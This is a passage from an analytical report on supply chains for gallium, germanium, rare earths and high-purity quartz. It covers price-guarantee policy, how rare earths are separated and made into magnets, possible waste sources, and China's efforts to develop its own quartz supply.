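One way to make such payments is a contract for difference, in which the government and the producer agree on a price. If the market price is lower, the government pays the producer the difference, and if it is higher, the producer pays the government the difference. With an agreed price of $500 a kilogram and a market price of $250, supporting all 150 tonnes from the Australian and Greek plants would cost $37.5 million a year. The government can instead promise to buy the metal for its stockpile.

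The Payne Institute favours these guarantees, together with grants and cheap loans for construction. It thinks tax credits would do little, because a refinery owner's decision depends on whether anyone will buy the gallium. CSIS suggests that allied governments buy jointly and tie their minimum prices to the Chinese domestic price, so that China can't gain by selling below cost. Private companies can agree to similar terms. MTM Critical Metals, which plans to recover gallium from industrial scrap in Texas, was reportedly negotiating a minimum price with the refiner Indium Corporation in 2025.

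Guaranteed purchases would ease the gallium chokepoint more than automation would, and sooner. Companies already know how to recover the metal, and the subsidies would be small. But the guarantee would have to continue after Chinese exports resumed. Low prices and a lack of government support closed an earlier Australian gallium plant, at Pinjarra, in the 1990s, and new plants would probably close too if the programme ended when exports resumed.

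Germanium is harder to secure with guarantees alone, because the plant that supplies it may close for other reasons. On the Payne Institute's assumptions, a tonne of zinc comes with about 76 grams of recoverable germanium. At the 2023 price, that germanium was worth $105, about 4% of the value of the zinc, so it could not have offset much of a fall in zinc prices when Nyrstar suspended its Tennessee mines. At the European price in May 2026, it was worth about $800. A guarantee near that price could help keep a mine open, but the government would then be paying to support zinc production as well.

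Automation can help by making zinc mining cheaper. If driverless equipment keeps a mine with germanium-rich ore in business, the germanium remains available too. The smelter's costs would still depend on electricity prices.

Cheaper processing could also make coal ash a practical source of germanium. If a tenth of ordinary coal's weight remains as ash, coal with 20 ppm of germanium leaves ash with up to 200 ppm, which is about the concentration at which the Payne Institute thinks recovery becomes worthwhile. A plant that recovered 70% of the germanium in such ash would have to treat about seven tonnes to produce a kilogram. At $100 a tonne, that would cost around $700 before purification. Power companies have already mined and burned the coal, and their old ash heaps will remain after the power stations close.

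Ash varies widely between heaps and within them. Automated sampling could find the richest parts, and a control system could adjust the acid and leaching time as the material changed. These would help more than anything automated mining could do for gallium. But an ash plant also has to remain viable if prices fall. At $1,353 per kilogram, the average price over the decade to 2025, it would have about $650 left for purification, construction and profit, so investors would probably want a purchase guarantee as well.

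## Rare earths and the cost of separating them

A gallium producer can add its equipment to an existing alumina refinery. Rare-earth producers outside China mostly have to build several new plants, because most customers need the ore to be chemically treated, separated, turned into metal and made into magnets. China's share is smallest in mining and much larger in the later steps, so cheaper mining would help least with the steps for which other countries most depend on China.

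### Common elements, few good deposits

The rare earths are 17 metals: scandium, yttrium and the 15 lanthanides, from lanthanum to lutetium. In minerals their atoms have usually lost three electrons, and most of the resulting ions are about the size of a calcium ion. They can therefore replace calcium in common minerals, much as gallium replaces aluminium, so most of the world's rare earths are scattered thinly through ordinary rock.

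As magma cools, the common minerals that crystallise first take in little of the rare earths, so the remaining liquid becomes richer in them. Some of the best deposits are in carbonatites, uncommon igneous rocks made mostly of carbonates, such as those at Bayan Obo in China and Mountain Pass in California. More than 200 minerals contain rare earths, according to the IEA's *Rare Earth Elements*, but only a few are worth mining.

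Rare-earth ions get slightly smaller from lanthanum to lutetium, because each element has one more proton than the last pulling on its electrons. The larger ions fit best in the minerals bastnaesite and monazite, so these ores yield mainly light rare earths, including neodymium and praseodymium. The smaller ions of the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, fit better in xenotime, a scarcer mineral. Clays are now a more important source of heavy rare earths than xenotime. Magnets that work at high temperatures usually contain both light and heavy rare earths, so their makers depend on two sets of mines.

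Johnston, of the US Geological Survey, estimates mine output in 2025 as follows:

| Country | Tonnes of rare-earth oxide | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China | 270,000 | 69% |
| United States | 51,000 | 13% |
| Australia | 29,000 | 7% |
| Myanmar | 22,000 | 6% |
| Thailand | 4,800 | 1% |
| All others | About 12,500 | 3% |

China's figure is its official quota and leaves out undocumented mining. Johnston estimated the output of Myanmar and Thailand from Chinese import records.

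China refines more than 90% of the world's magnet rare earths and makes more than 90% of its sintered magnets, the strongest kind. The supply of heavy rare earths is also more concentrated than that of rare earths overall. Myanmar mined more than 40% of the world's dysprosium and terbium in 2024, China mined most of the rest, and Myanmar has long sent its output to China for refining.

These shares can change a lot in twenty years. Japan made nearly half of the world's sintered magnets in 2005, but only about 5% in 2024.

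### From rock to magnet

A hard-rock mine crushes and grinds its ore, then uses flotation, magnets or gravity to collect the rare-earth minerals into a concentrate. Weak acid barely dissolves these minerals, so the next plant has to "crack" them to release the rare earths. The plant cracks monazite by baking the concentrate with strong sulphuric acid or heating it with caustic soda. Bastnaesite is easier because roasting drives off its carbon dioxide, after which hydrochloric acid dissolves much of what remains.

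Roasting also oxidises cerium to a form that weak acid leaves behind. At a mine like Mountain Pass, where cerium makes up about half of the rare earths, this greatly reduces the amount the plant has to separate later.

Monazite contains radioactive thorium. To remove it, the plant makes the solution slightly less acidic, so that the thorium precipitates while the rare earths stay dissolved. The thorium must then be stored. Brazil classes such residue as radioactive waste under its national nuclear commission, and the IEA reports that export is currently the only way to dispose of it. Uncertainty about waste often delays a project's approval more than the mining permit does. Cracking and leaching cost 2.5 to 10 times as much to run outside China as in China, because of stricter environmental rules, more expensive chemicals and energy, and the handling of radioactive by-products.

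The purified solution yields a mixed carbonate or oxalate, which is stable enough to ship. A separation plant redissolves it and produces individual oxides. Catalyst makers and glass polishers can use the oxides directly, but magnet makers need metal. To make neodymium, a smelter dissolves the oxide in molten salt and passes an electric current through the melt. Heavy rare earths usually go through a vacuum furnace, where a more reactive metal such as calcium removes the other elements.

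The magnet factory melts the neodymium with iron and boron, casts the alloy into thin flakes and mills these to a fine powder. It presses the powder in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, then heats it until they fuse. If a magnet will get hot in use, the factory can then coat it with dysprosium or terbium and heat it again. The heavy metal spreads along the boundaries between grains, where it is most effective. This process, called grain boundary diffusion, uses much less dysprosium than mixing the metal into the whole alloy.

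### Why neighbouring elements are hard to separate

Each lanthanide has one more electron than the element before it. McNulty, Hazen and Park explain in *Processing the ores of rare-earth elements* (2022) that these added electrons are far from the outer ones that take part in chemical reactions, so the elements behave almost identically in water. Their ions differ mainly in size, each only about 1% smaller than the last.

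Separation plants use this difference in solvent extraction. They mix the acidic solution with an oily liquid containing a compound that binds smaller ions slightly more strongly, then let the two liquids separate. If elements A and B have a separation factor of 2, the ratio of A to B in the oil is twice the ratio in the acidic solution.

One such contact, called a stage, separates the elements only slightly, so plants connect many stages in a row. The oil flows one way and the water the other, so that ideally each stage doubles the ratio again.

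Suppose a plant has to split an equal mix of A and B into two streams, each 99.9% pure. At one end the ratio of A to B must be 999 to 1, and at the other it must be 1 to 999. The ratio changes by a factor of 999 × 999, or about a million, and the number of stages is the number of doublings this requires:

**N = ln(999 × 999) ÷ ln 2 = 13.8 ÷ 0.69 ≈ 20**

Other separation factors and purities give these minimums:

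| Separation factor | Stages for 99.9% purity | Stages for 99.99% purity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 20 | 27 |
| 1.5 | 35 | 46 |
| 1.3 | 53 | 71 |

A real plant needs many more stages than the minimum of 20. The formula assumes that every stage reaches equilibrium and that the plant returns almost all of its output to the ends of the row to keep the streams pure, which would leave almost nothing to sell. Distillation columns follow the same equation, and a common rule of thumb for them is to build twice the minimum, or 40 stages here.

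That is for one split, and producing ten pure elements from a mixture takes nine. At 40 stages each, that makes 360 stages, not counting the tanks that wash the oil and strip the metal from it. The IEA says separation usually takes dozens to hundreds of stages, and that heavy rare earths can need up to 40 times as many as light ones. Neodymium and praseodymium are especially hard to separate from each other, but magnet makers can use them as a mixture, so plants often skip that split.

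The table also suggests that research could save the most by raising the separation factor. A new compound that raised it from 1.5 to 2 would remove more than 40% of the stages, along with their tanks and solvent.

### Heavy rare earths from clay

In the warm, wet hills of southern China and northern Myanmar, rain has slowly broken down granite and released rare earth ions, which stuck to the surface of clay particles. This clay often contains only about 0.1% rare earths, compared with 7% in the ore at Mountain Pass, but a larger share of those are heavy rare earths.

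Workers drill holes into a hillside and pour in a solution of ammonium sulphate. Three ammonium ions, each with one positive charge, replace one rare-earth ion on the clay, and the rare earth flows downhill with the solution. Workers collect the solution at the bottom and precipitate the rare earths from it.

A mine needs about 42 tonnes of clay to produce a kilogram of dysprosium if the clay contains 40 ppm of the metal and 60% is recovered. Digging up and grinding that clay at $20 a tonne would cost more than $800, about three times what the dysprosium was worth at 2025 prices. Leaching the clay with a salt solution avoids nearly all of this cost. According to the IEA, hard-rock projects need almost twice as much capital as clay projects and cost three times as much to run.

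With this method, solution that escapes the collection system carries ammonium, sulphate and heavy metals into groundwater and streams, and the contamination continues after the miners leave. Illegal operations, which are common in this business, publish no figures on it. Part of China's and Myanmar's advantage in heavy rare earths has therefore come from leaving people downstream to live with the pollution.

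Other countries have similar clay, including Brazil, Malaysia, Laos and Madagascar. Serra Verde, a mine in Brazil, extracts a mixed concentrate with a salt solution and no acid. Brazil's output rose from 560 tonnes in 2024 to 2,000 in 2025. Johnston (2026) reports in *Rare Earths (Heavy)* that a US government lender approved $465 million for Serra Verde in November 2025. Companies can also recycle the ammonium sulphate or use magnesium sulphate instead, though a leak would still put sulphate in the water.

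Automated haulage would save little at a mine that barely moves ground. Sensors and automatic valves could help more, by detecting leaks early and sending leaching solution only where it still recovers metal. If these controls persuaded regulators in Brazil or Malaysia to permit more clay mining, they would increase the supply of dysprosium more than driverless trucks would.

### Ash, gypsum, red mud, mine water and the seabed

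Several kinds of waste contain as much rare earth as the clays. For a rough comparison, suppose that 20% of the rare earths in each is neodymium and praseodymium, 3% is dysprosium and 0.5% is terbium. At 2025 export prices, a kilogram of mixed oxide with this composition contains $26 worth of magnet metals. The grades below are round figures because each source varies widely.

| Source | Rare earths (ppm) | Magnet metals per tonne | Main difficulty |
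|---|---|---|---|
| Coal ash | 450 | $12 | Much of the metal is locked in glassy particles |
| Ordinary phosphogypsum | 250 | $7 | Low grade, and some radium |
| Phosphogypsum at Phalaborwa, South Africa | 4,400 | $110 | Few other heaps are as rich |
| Red mud | 1,000 | $26 | Alkaline, so it uses up acid |
| Sludge from treating mine drainage | 700 | $18 | Small volumes at each site |
| Seabed mud near Minamitorishima, Japan | 3,000 | $80 | Nearly 6,000 metres of water |
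| *Southern Chinese clay, for comparison* | 1,000 | $26 | Pollution of groundwater |

Clay is no richer in rare earths than red mud, but a cheap salt solution can extract them from clay at ordinary temperatures, while red mud and the other wastes are all harder to process.

A plant that recovered half of the magnet metals in coal ash would earn about $6 a tonne, compared with around $190 from germanium-rich ash at germanium's ten-year average price. Rare earths might add a little income to a germanium plant, since its acid would already have dissolved some of them.

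Phosphogypsum is the residue left when fertiliser makers treat phosphate rock with sulphuric acid. Most of it contains too little rare earth material to be useful. At Phalaborwa the original rock was a carbonatite, and the heaps contain enough rare earths to compete with some planned mines. The fertiliser company has already paid for the mining and grinding. A processing plant still has to dissolve the metals and deal with a lot of dissolved calcium, and nobody has run the whole process at full scale.

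If a tonne of red mud takes 300 kg of sulphuric acid at $100 a tonne, the acid costs $30, which is more than all the magnet metals in the mud are worth. Acid became harder to buy in 2026. The IEA reports that conflict in the Middle East cut the supply of sulphur, China then restricted sulphuric acid exports, and acid overtook energy as the largest cost in some mineral processing. Red mud also contains scandium, which can be worth more than the other rare earths, but the world uses only tens of tonnes of it a year, so a few plants would saturate the market.

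Acidic water draining from old coal mines already contains dissolved rare earths, and the site's owner usually has to treat it anyway, but the concentrations are low. At half a gram per cubic metre, a site that treats 200 cubic metres an hour would collect less than a tonne of mixed rare earths a year, containing about $23,000 worth of magnet metals. West Virginia University has run a pilot plant at one such site. Recovering these metals can help pay for cleaning up rivers, but matching the output of a small mine would take hundreds of sites.

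Japan is testing the most ambitious source, which is mud from the deep seabed. In early 2026 the drilling ship *Chikyu* brought up rare-earth mud near the island of Minamitorishima, and Japan plans to try lifting 350 tonnes a day in 2027. At 3,000 ppm, that mud would contain about $27,000 worth of magnet metals a day, while a deep-water drilling ship usually costs several hundred thousand dollars a day to hire. A commercial system would have to lift at least ten times as much just to pay for the ship. Robots could reduce the crew, but pumping mud up almost six kilometres would still take the same energy.

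Higher prices would change some of these results. In April 2026, dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China. If both metals sold for five times their 2025 export prices, the values in the table would nearly triple. But to count on those values, an investor would have to believe the price gap would last for the life of the plant.

Biological methods are no closer to commercial use. Reeves (2025), in *Rare Earth Processing*, places leaching with microbes at level 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, meaning it works in a laboratory. According to the IEA, the right microbe depends on the minerals present, so a strain that works on one heap may fail on another.

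The best waste source so far, monazite, is much richer. Companies collect it when they mine beach sands for titanium and zirconium minerals, and they long treated it as a nuisance because it contains thorium. Iluka, an Australian company, has a large stockpile at Eneabba in Western Australia and is building a refinery to process it. The sand plant has already concentrated the monazite, so Iluka avoids the low-grade problem.

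### Five kilograms of cerium and lanthanum

No mine can produce neodymium alone. Neodymium and praseodymium, which are used in magnets, make up about 16% of the rare-earth oxide at Mountain Pass, while cerium and lanthanum make up about 82%. Each kilogram of neodymium and praseodymium oxide therefore comes with about five kilograms of cerium and lanthanum oxide.

Johnston gives 2025 prices of $69 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide, $1.71 for cerium oxide and $1.00 for lanthanum oxide. The five kilograms are worth about $7 if the company can sell them. Cerium is used in catalysts and glass polish, and lanthanum in oil-refining catalysts, but these markets grow slowly.

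The IEA calls this the "basket problem". If new mines with ore like Mountain Pass's supplied another 10,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium oxide a year, they would also dig up about 51,000 tonnes of cerium and lanthanum oxides, nearly half as much as the world now uses. Cerium and lanthanum prices would fall, and some of the material would probably end up in storage or waste ponds.

Sales of the magnet metals therefore have to cover almost all of the operation's costs. A kilogram of mixed oxide from Mountain Pass is worth about $12 after separation, of which $11 comes from neodymium and praseodymium. If their price halves, the mine's income falls by almost half.

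Clays have a better mixture because weathering oxidises cerium, which makes it stick in the soil, so the salt solution picks up relatively little of it. The seabed mud is also poor in cerium. But automation can't change the proportions in an ore, and a cheaper mine that expanded output would add to the surplus.

### New separation and magnet plants

Johnston estimates that US production of separated compounds and metals rose from 800 tonnes in 2023 to 8,900 in 2025. Mine output of concentrate grew more slowly over the same period, from 41,600 to 51,000 tonnes, but the United States still mines far more than it separates. It now keeps much more of its material at home, as exports of ores and compounds fell from 37,500 tonnes in 2024 to 14,000 in 2025.

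Lynas refines Australian ore in Malaysia, and smaller plants operate in Estonia, France and Vietnam. Together with the American plants, they made rare-earth refining slightly less concentrated in 2025. Refining became more concentrated for most other minerals the IEA tracks.

The plants outside China and Myanmar are still too small for the demand there, particularly at the end of the chain:

| Stage | Share of demand that existing plants outside China and Myanmar meet | Expected output in 2035, including announced projects |
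|---|---|---|
| Mining | 45% | Over 50,000 tonnes |
| Refining | 20% | Under 40,000 tonnes |
| Magnets | 14% | 18,000 tonnes |

The tonnages count only the four magnet metals. Demand outside China is about 40,000 tonnes now, and the IEA expects it to grow by half by 2035. The planned 18,000 tonnes would go into about 57,000 tonnes of magnets and alloys, equal to the weight of magnets China exported in 2025. Even if companies completed every project on time, they would need a decade to reach that volume.

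Heavy rare-earth separation is further behind. At least five companies were developing commercial separation in the United States in 2025, but none was producing steadily at commercial scale. MP Materials, which owns Mountain Pass, received a $150 million government loan for a heavy rare-earth plant there, and S&P Global reported in March 2026 that separation was due to begin that year. Lynas has announced another plant in Malaysia.

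The IEA estimates that meeting all rare earth demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, with roughly half going to refining, a third to magnets and only about $9 billion to mining.

Governments have started to guarantee prices. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense promised MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium oxide for ten years. If the company sold 6,000 tonnes a year and the price stayed at its 2025 average of $69, the guarantee would cost the department about $246 million a year. It cost nothing in early 2026, when the price was above $110.

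Price support is an expensive way to improve a project's expected return. For a typical refinery outside China, the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) calculates that it adds 2.4 percentage points to the annual return and costs the government about $18 million a year. Construction grants add 1.3 points for $3.5 million, less than half as much per point, but they don't keep a plant open when prices collapse.

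Manufacturers could pay these costs themselves with little effect on their customers. Tripling rare-earth prices would make a car about 0.1% more expensive. A magnet maker would suffer far more, because rare earths account for about 40% of its costs. It would also lose orders to any competitor that kept buying Chinese oxide.

### Using less dysprosium

According to the IEA, magnets in electric-car motors contain about 8.5–11% heavy rare earths by weight. A kilogram of magnet with 9% dysprosium needs about $25 of dysprosium oxide at the 2025 export price, or around $125 at five times that price. The neodymium and praseodymium in it cost about $16. A carmaker that has to buy outside China therefore has a strong reason to remove the dysprosium, even though it makes up less of the magnet.

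The simplest way to reduce a magnet's need for heavy rare earths is to keep the motor cooler. Magnet makers can also make the grains smaller or apply dysprosium only at the grain boundaries. James Litinsky, chief executive of MP Materials, says one major magnet buyer has removed heavy rare earths from its specification, according to S&P Global. MP Materials sells neodymium and praseodymium, so it has an interest in promoting this change, but the prices make the claim plausible.

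After China restricted dysprosium in April 2025, other manufacturers replaced it with holmium, and China restricted holmium too that October. Replacing one heavy rare earth with another leaves the buyer dependent on the same refineries. Designs that need less of all rare earths are safer. Vestas, a Danish wind-turbine maker, says its geared turbines can use a tenth as much rare-earth material as turbines without gears. Japan's rare-earth demand is still nearly 30% below its 2010 level, after the government helped companies redesign motors and hard drives.

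Data centres need relatively little rare-earth magnet material. The IEA calculates that China's 2025 magnet exports would be enough for 6,700 AI data centres, or about 8.5 tonnes each. The magnets in fans and hard drives run much cooler than those in car motors, so they need little or no dysprosium. At $300 a kilogram, which is probably well above the normal price, 8.5 tonnes would cost about $2.6 million. That is a trivial part of the cost of a large AI data centre, so a cloud company could stockpile several years' supply.

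The IEA nevertheless includes more than $350 billion of servers in the $6.5 trillion of yearly production that it says China's suspended October 2025 controls could put at risk. That total is the full sales value of every affected product, assuming China grants no licences and nobody redesigns anything. It shows how widely magnets are used, but it is a poor estimate of what a cut-off would cost. A stockpile of fans and drives would prevent most of the loss for server makers.

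### Mining, separation or know-how

Labour at the mine is a small part of the cost. American rare-earth mines and mills employed 670 people in 2025. If each worker cost $100,000 a year, labour came to $1.30 per kilogram of mixed oxide, or about $8 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium oxide. Replacing every worker with a machine would save less per kilogram than the change in the price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide between 2024 and 2025.

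Better prospecting would not help much either. The IEA's *Innovation in mining, refining and recycling to promote diversification* says AI can cut drilling costs by up to 60% and raise exploration success rates up to fourfold. These are upper limits, and light rare earths are not short of known deposits. AI could be more useful for finding clay rich in dysprosium.

The refinery itself costs much more than the miners' wages. The IEA puts refining projects at around $200,000 per tonne of yearly capacity. Eneabba looks cheaper, at roughly $80,000 per tonne based on the Australian government's loan of A$1.65 billion (about US$1.1 billion). At a 10% return over twenty years, these figures add $9 to $24 to the cost of each kilogram of mixed oxide. A kilogram of the Mountain Pass mix would sell for only $12, so plants at the upper end can't pay for themselves at 2025 prices unless their ore contains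 more of the valuable metals.

If robots halved construction costs, rare-earth producers would save $5 to $12 per kilogram, at least three times what they would save by eliminating all wages at the mine. Automation would therefore help them more by building refineries than by driving trucks.

A refinery is also difficult to run because a change in flow at one end of a row of several hundred tanks can take days or weeks to affect the other end, and by then operators may have made more changes. To predict the result, operators need to know how each element divides between oil and water at every acidity and concentration. The IEA finds a serious shortage of this data outside China, particularly for mixed feeds such as monazite.

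Automated laboratories can fill this gap. Testing every combination of ten acidities, ten metal concentrations, five solvent strengths and five temperatures takes 2,500 small experiments. At 100 a day, a robot could finish in under a month. Engineers could then use the results to simulate the plant and train its control system before it opened. Aclara Resources, which plans to mine clays in Brazil and Chile, is working with Argonne National Laboratory on AI models for its pilot separation plant in Virginia. A US Energy Department laboratory has agreed to develop a similar simulation with USA Rare Earth.

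New methods could replace the rows of tanks, but most are at an early stage. Reeves rates solvent extraction at level 9, the top of the readiness scale. Ionic liquids, which are salts that stay liquid at low temperatures, are at 6 or 7, while membranes and chromatography are at 3 or 4. The American company ReElement is developing a chromatography process, in which elements travel down a column at different speeds.

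Magnet making is harder to learn from small experiments. A factory has to press, heat, cut and coat full-size magnets, see which fail, and adjust the process. Robots could run more trials, but each trial still needs furnace time, and a carmaker will test the finished magnets before it places a large order. Experienced staff in China and, for the most advanced magnets, Japan hold much of the existing knowledge.

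Part of that knowledge is built into the machines, which foreign companies struggle to buy. Equipment for making metal, alloys and magnets can cost 5 to 12 times as much outside China and take two to three times as long to arrive. The IEA found only one supplier outside China that sells equipment for grain boundary diffusion, and it charges about 12 times the Chinese price. Patents also cover the process, and China restricts exports of the technology.

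Process know-how, including the ability to make this equipment, is therefore the main limit on replacing China's supply. Automation could probably shorten the learning period for separation by years, because much of what operators lack is data that robots can collect. Its effect on magnets is less certain. The best early sign of progress there would be a non-Chinese company selling strip casters and presses at close to Chinese prices. Cheaper automated mining would mostly produce more concentrate, and the refineries needed to process it have not yet been built.

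## High-purity quartz and silicon

Cheaper mining would do even less for silicon than for rare earths, because the rock is common and most of the cost comes from purifying it. The scarce mineral in wafer production is the quartz used to make crucibles. The United States has the best deposit, and China is a customer. Some American writers want the United States to use that quartz as leverage against China. Whether this would work depends on how quickly China could replace the quartz and how much it has stockpiled.

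### From quartzite to a silicon crystal

A silicon smelter starts with quartzite, a rock that is almost entirely quartz, or silicon dioxide. The smelter heats lumps of it with coal or charcoal in an electric furnace to about 2,000°C. The carbon carries off the oxygen and leaves liquid silicon:

**SiO₂ + 2C → Si + 2CO**

Silicon metal is about 99% pure. In *Silicon*, Schnebele describes the raw material for it as abundant and adequate for many decades. China made 4 million of the 4.6 million tonnes of silicon metal produced worldwide in 2025, excluding US output, which is confidential. US buyers paid an average of $1.30 a pound, or $2.87 a kilogram.

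A polysilicon plant purifies silicon metal by reacting it with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32°C. The plant distils this liquid repeatedly to remove impurities, then passes the vapour, mixed with hydrogen, over silicon rods at about 1,100°C, and pure silicon builds up on them. Chip-grade polysilicon is at least 99.9999999% pure, which means it contains at most one part per billion of impurities.

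Solar cells take most of the world's polysilicon and can use a less pure grade than chips. The accounting firm EY (2026) reports that the chip grade is only 2.4% of production, and that the US share of world capacity fell from 50% in 2005 to less than 2% in 2024. The two grades share many costs. According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *Minimum U.S. Import Prices, Tariffs Set for Polysilicon and Derivatives*, the US government reasons that producers need large solar sales to keep down the unit cost of chip-grade material too.

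The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Polysilicon and Its Derivatives* (2026) concludes that the country can't make enough semiconductors without a secure domestic supply of polysilicon. The proclamation, signed in August 2026, sets minimum import prices of $21 a kilogram for polysilicon and $100 a kilogram for silicon ingots and wafers from 4 December 2026, according to SMM's *US Finalizes Section 232 Measures on Polysilicon* (2026). Minimum prices can keep a plant open, but they can't bring its product up to the quality customers need. Three companies made polysilicon in the United States in 2025. Another plant had stopped making it at the end of 2024 because it could not meet its customer's requirements for quality and volume.

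China also has less control over chip-grade polysilicon than its share of all polysilicon suggests, because the main suppliers of that grade include Hemlock in Michigan, Wacker in Germany and Tokuyama in Japan.

A crystal grower melts the polysilicon in a quartz crucible at just over 1,400°C and dips a small seed crystal into the surface. As the grower slowly pulls the seed up and rotates it, silicon freezes onto it in the same atomic pattern. This method, the Czochralski process, produces a single cylindrical crystal that can weigh a few hundred kilograms, and each run uses up one crucible.

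### How the crucible contaminates the silicon

Molten silicon slowly dissolves quartz. If 300 kg of silicon dissolves 3 kg of its crucible, and the quartz contains 10 ppm of impurities, the crucible adds 30 mg of impurities to the silicon. The polysilicon adds less than 0.3 mg. The crucible therefore contributes at least 100 times as much contamination as the polysilicon, even when it is made from the purest quartz that miners can supply.

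The crystal can tolerate this because most metals stay in the melt as silicon freezes. The concentration of iron in the solid is about a hundred-thousandth of that in the melt. Boron is much harder to exclude, since its concentration in the solid is about 80% of that in the melt. Growers deliberately add boron to control how well the silicon conducts, but only about one atom for every 40 million silicon atoms, so a little extra from the crucible can spoil the result.

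Even tiny amounts of iron or copper can make a transistor leak current. Sodium, potassium and lithium do most of their damage earlier, by making the crucible's glassy wall soften or crystallise. If a flake of crystallised quartz breaks off and reaches the growing silicon, it can disrupt the silicon's atomic pattern, and the grower may have to melt the crystal and start again.

A quartz supplier therefore has to meet a separate limit for each element, as Goodin notes, and total purity is only a rough guide. Whether a plant can meet those limits depends on where the impurities are. Crushing, washing and sorting remove separate grains of feldspar and mica. Acid dissolves impurities on surfaces and in cracks, and treatment with hot chlorine gas can remove some of the sodium and potassium. But aluminium and titanium atoms that have replaced silicon inside the quartz crystal remain unless the plant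 breaks down the crystal.

Quartz producers face Skinner's barrier in reverse, since they want to remove the foreign atoms scattered through the mineral rather than collect them. They look for quartz that formed with few of these atoms, and little of it exists.

### Spruce Pine

The quartz around Spruce Pine is in pegmatite, a coarse-grained rock that formed from magma. TechSpot's *Two mines in North Carolina are the world's only producer* dates it to about 380 million years ago, when Africa and North America collided. The American Ceramic Society's *Strategic silica sourcing* dates it to roughly 350 million years ago and says the collision pushed the bedrock as far as 15 miles underground. The rock melted there with almost no water and took about 100 million years to cool. Quartz from wetter magma often contains tiny bubbles of salty water, which contaminate it with sodium and potassium.

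Sibelco, a Belgian company, and The Quartz Corp, which has French and Norwegian owners, produce the quartz and also recover feldspar and mica from the same rock. At least one of them sends its product overseas for further processing, so even the American part of this supply chain passes through other countries.

Estimates of Spruce Pine's market share depend on which quartz is counted. The American Ceramic Society estimates that Spruce Pine accounts for 70–90% of the high-purity quartz for crucibles. Energy Connects' *China Announces Quartz Discovery Vital to Chips to Rival US Mine* attributes more than 80% of all commercial high-purity quartz to two mines near the town.

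That second figure may be too high. In *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, Chen, Thomas and Johnson, analysts at the consultancy CRU, estimate that Sibelco, The Quartz Corp and China's Pacific Quartz together shipped about 85% of the world's high-purity quartz in 2023. Unless Pacific Quartz's share was very small, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, the two Spruce Pine companies, shipped less than 80%. But the analysts also consider those two the only companies able to make the most advanced grades economically and at scale.

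US production is also poorly documented. Goodin estimates that American companies sold or used about 100,000 tonnes in 2025, down from 200,000 in 2024, but rounds each figure to the nearest 100,000 to protect company secrets. Prices range from $500 to $12,000 a tonne, which suggests that much of this quartz would be useless for chip-grade crucibles.

Chipmaking probably needs much less. If the world makes about 2 million tonnes of polysilicon a year, chipmaking's 2.4% share is 48,000 tonnes. A large crucible might weigh 50 kg and hold 300 kg of silicon. At that ratio, the chip industry would use about 8,000 tonnes of crucible quartz a year. Solar demand was far higher, rising from 28,000 tonnes in 2021 to 65,000 in 2023, according to Chen and colleagues.

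### The 2024 hurricane

Hurricane Helene stopped production at Spruce Pine in late September 2024. It blocked roads, cut off electricity and flooded the area. Hunterbrook's *We've Got a Lot of People Killed Here* warned that prices could rise for many products if the shortage outlasted stockpiles.

Sibelco restarted within a few weeks, and Chen and colleagues found that stocks were large enough to prevent serious problems. Companies had kept them relatively high because they depended on so few suppliers. TechInsights' *Chip Wars* called the effect on semiconductor markets "virtually non-existent".

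The closure showed that users held at least several weeks of stock, but it didn't test the effect of losing the mines for a year. The same hurricane a year earlier could have caused a real shortage. Average quartz prices had risen from under $10 a kilogram in 2021 to over $20 in 2023 as solar production grew. By 2024 China had too much solar manufacturing capacity, and quartz prices had fallen sharply, though less for the best grades.

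The American Ceramic Society claims that advanced chip production worldwide would stop within months if Spruce Pine stopped shipping. The chip industry would probably last longer, because it could outbid solar manufacturers for the quartz already in stock. If even a fifth of the quartz that solar companies used in 2023 was good enough for chips, those 13,000 tonnes would have been enough to make the world's chip crucibles for more than a year.

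### China's search for its own quartz

China's Ministry of Natural Resources announced deposits of high-purity quartz in Henan and Xinjiang on 10 April 2025, while China and the United States were rapidly raising tariffs on each other. Geologists had found the deposits in December 2020 and October 2021, according to Energy Connects, so the ministry may have timed the announcement to make American leverage look weaker. Project Blue's *China strategically lists HPQ ore as 174th mineral resource type* (2025) reports that the ministry also made high-purity quartz the country's 174th officially recognised mineral.

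Goodin puts the announced reserves at over 35 million tonnes. At 8,000 tonnes a year, that would supply the world's chip crucibles for more than 4,000 years. But the quartz isn't yet pure enough:

| Quartz | Silica content | Total impurities |
|---|---|---|
| Best grades from Spruce Pine | Above 99.999% | Under 10 ppm |
| Henan and Xinjiang, initial tests | 99.995–99.998% | 20–50 ppm |
| Tibet, estimated potential | Above 99.995% | Under 50 ppm |

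The purest Chinese sample in the initial tests therefore had at least twice the impurities of the best Spruce Pine quartz. Better processing might close that gap if the impurities are on surfaces or in separate grains, but probably not if most of them are aluminium atoms inside the crystals.

*Tibet quartz discovery boosts China's self-sufficiency push for hi-tech materials* (Bela, 2026) describes a study of Tibetan leucogranites, pale granites with little iron. The researchers concluded that the rocks could yield high-purity quartz, but developing a working mine would take much more work, and all the quartz would have to be transported from a remote region.

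Chinese companies have made more progress with the quartz parts inside chipmaking tools. These parts, which include the tubes and racks that hold wafers in a furnace, touch finished wafers rather than molten silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* reported in September 2026 that Pacific Quartz already supplied two leading toolmakers, Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan, and that a Chinese memory manufacturer had approved Pacific Quartz's products. For crucibles, the only other significant source was a Russian company with modest output.

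Another Chinese company, Grandit, announced a quartz materials plant the same month. Yicai Global's *China's Grandit Jumps on USD164 Million Plan* puts the planned capacity at 2,220 tonnes a year. The first phase would make 720 tonnes, cost about $50 million and open within 28 months. Grandit plans to use technology from Heraeus Conamic UK, a British supplier that it formed a joint venture to buy for up to £14.1 million. The plant will probably make material for tool parts rather than crucibles, but the purchase shows how cheaply a Chinese company can acquire foreign experience in this industry. The United States couldn't have blocked the purchase without Britain's help.

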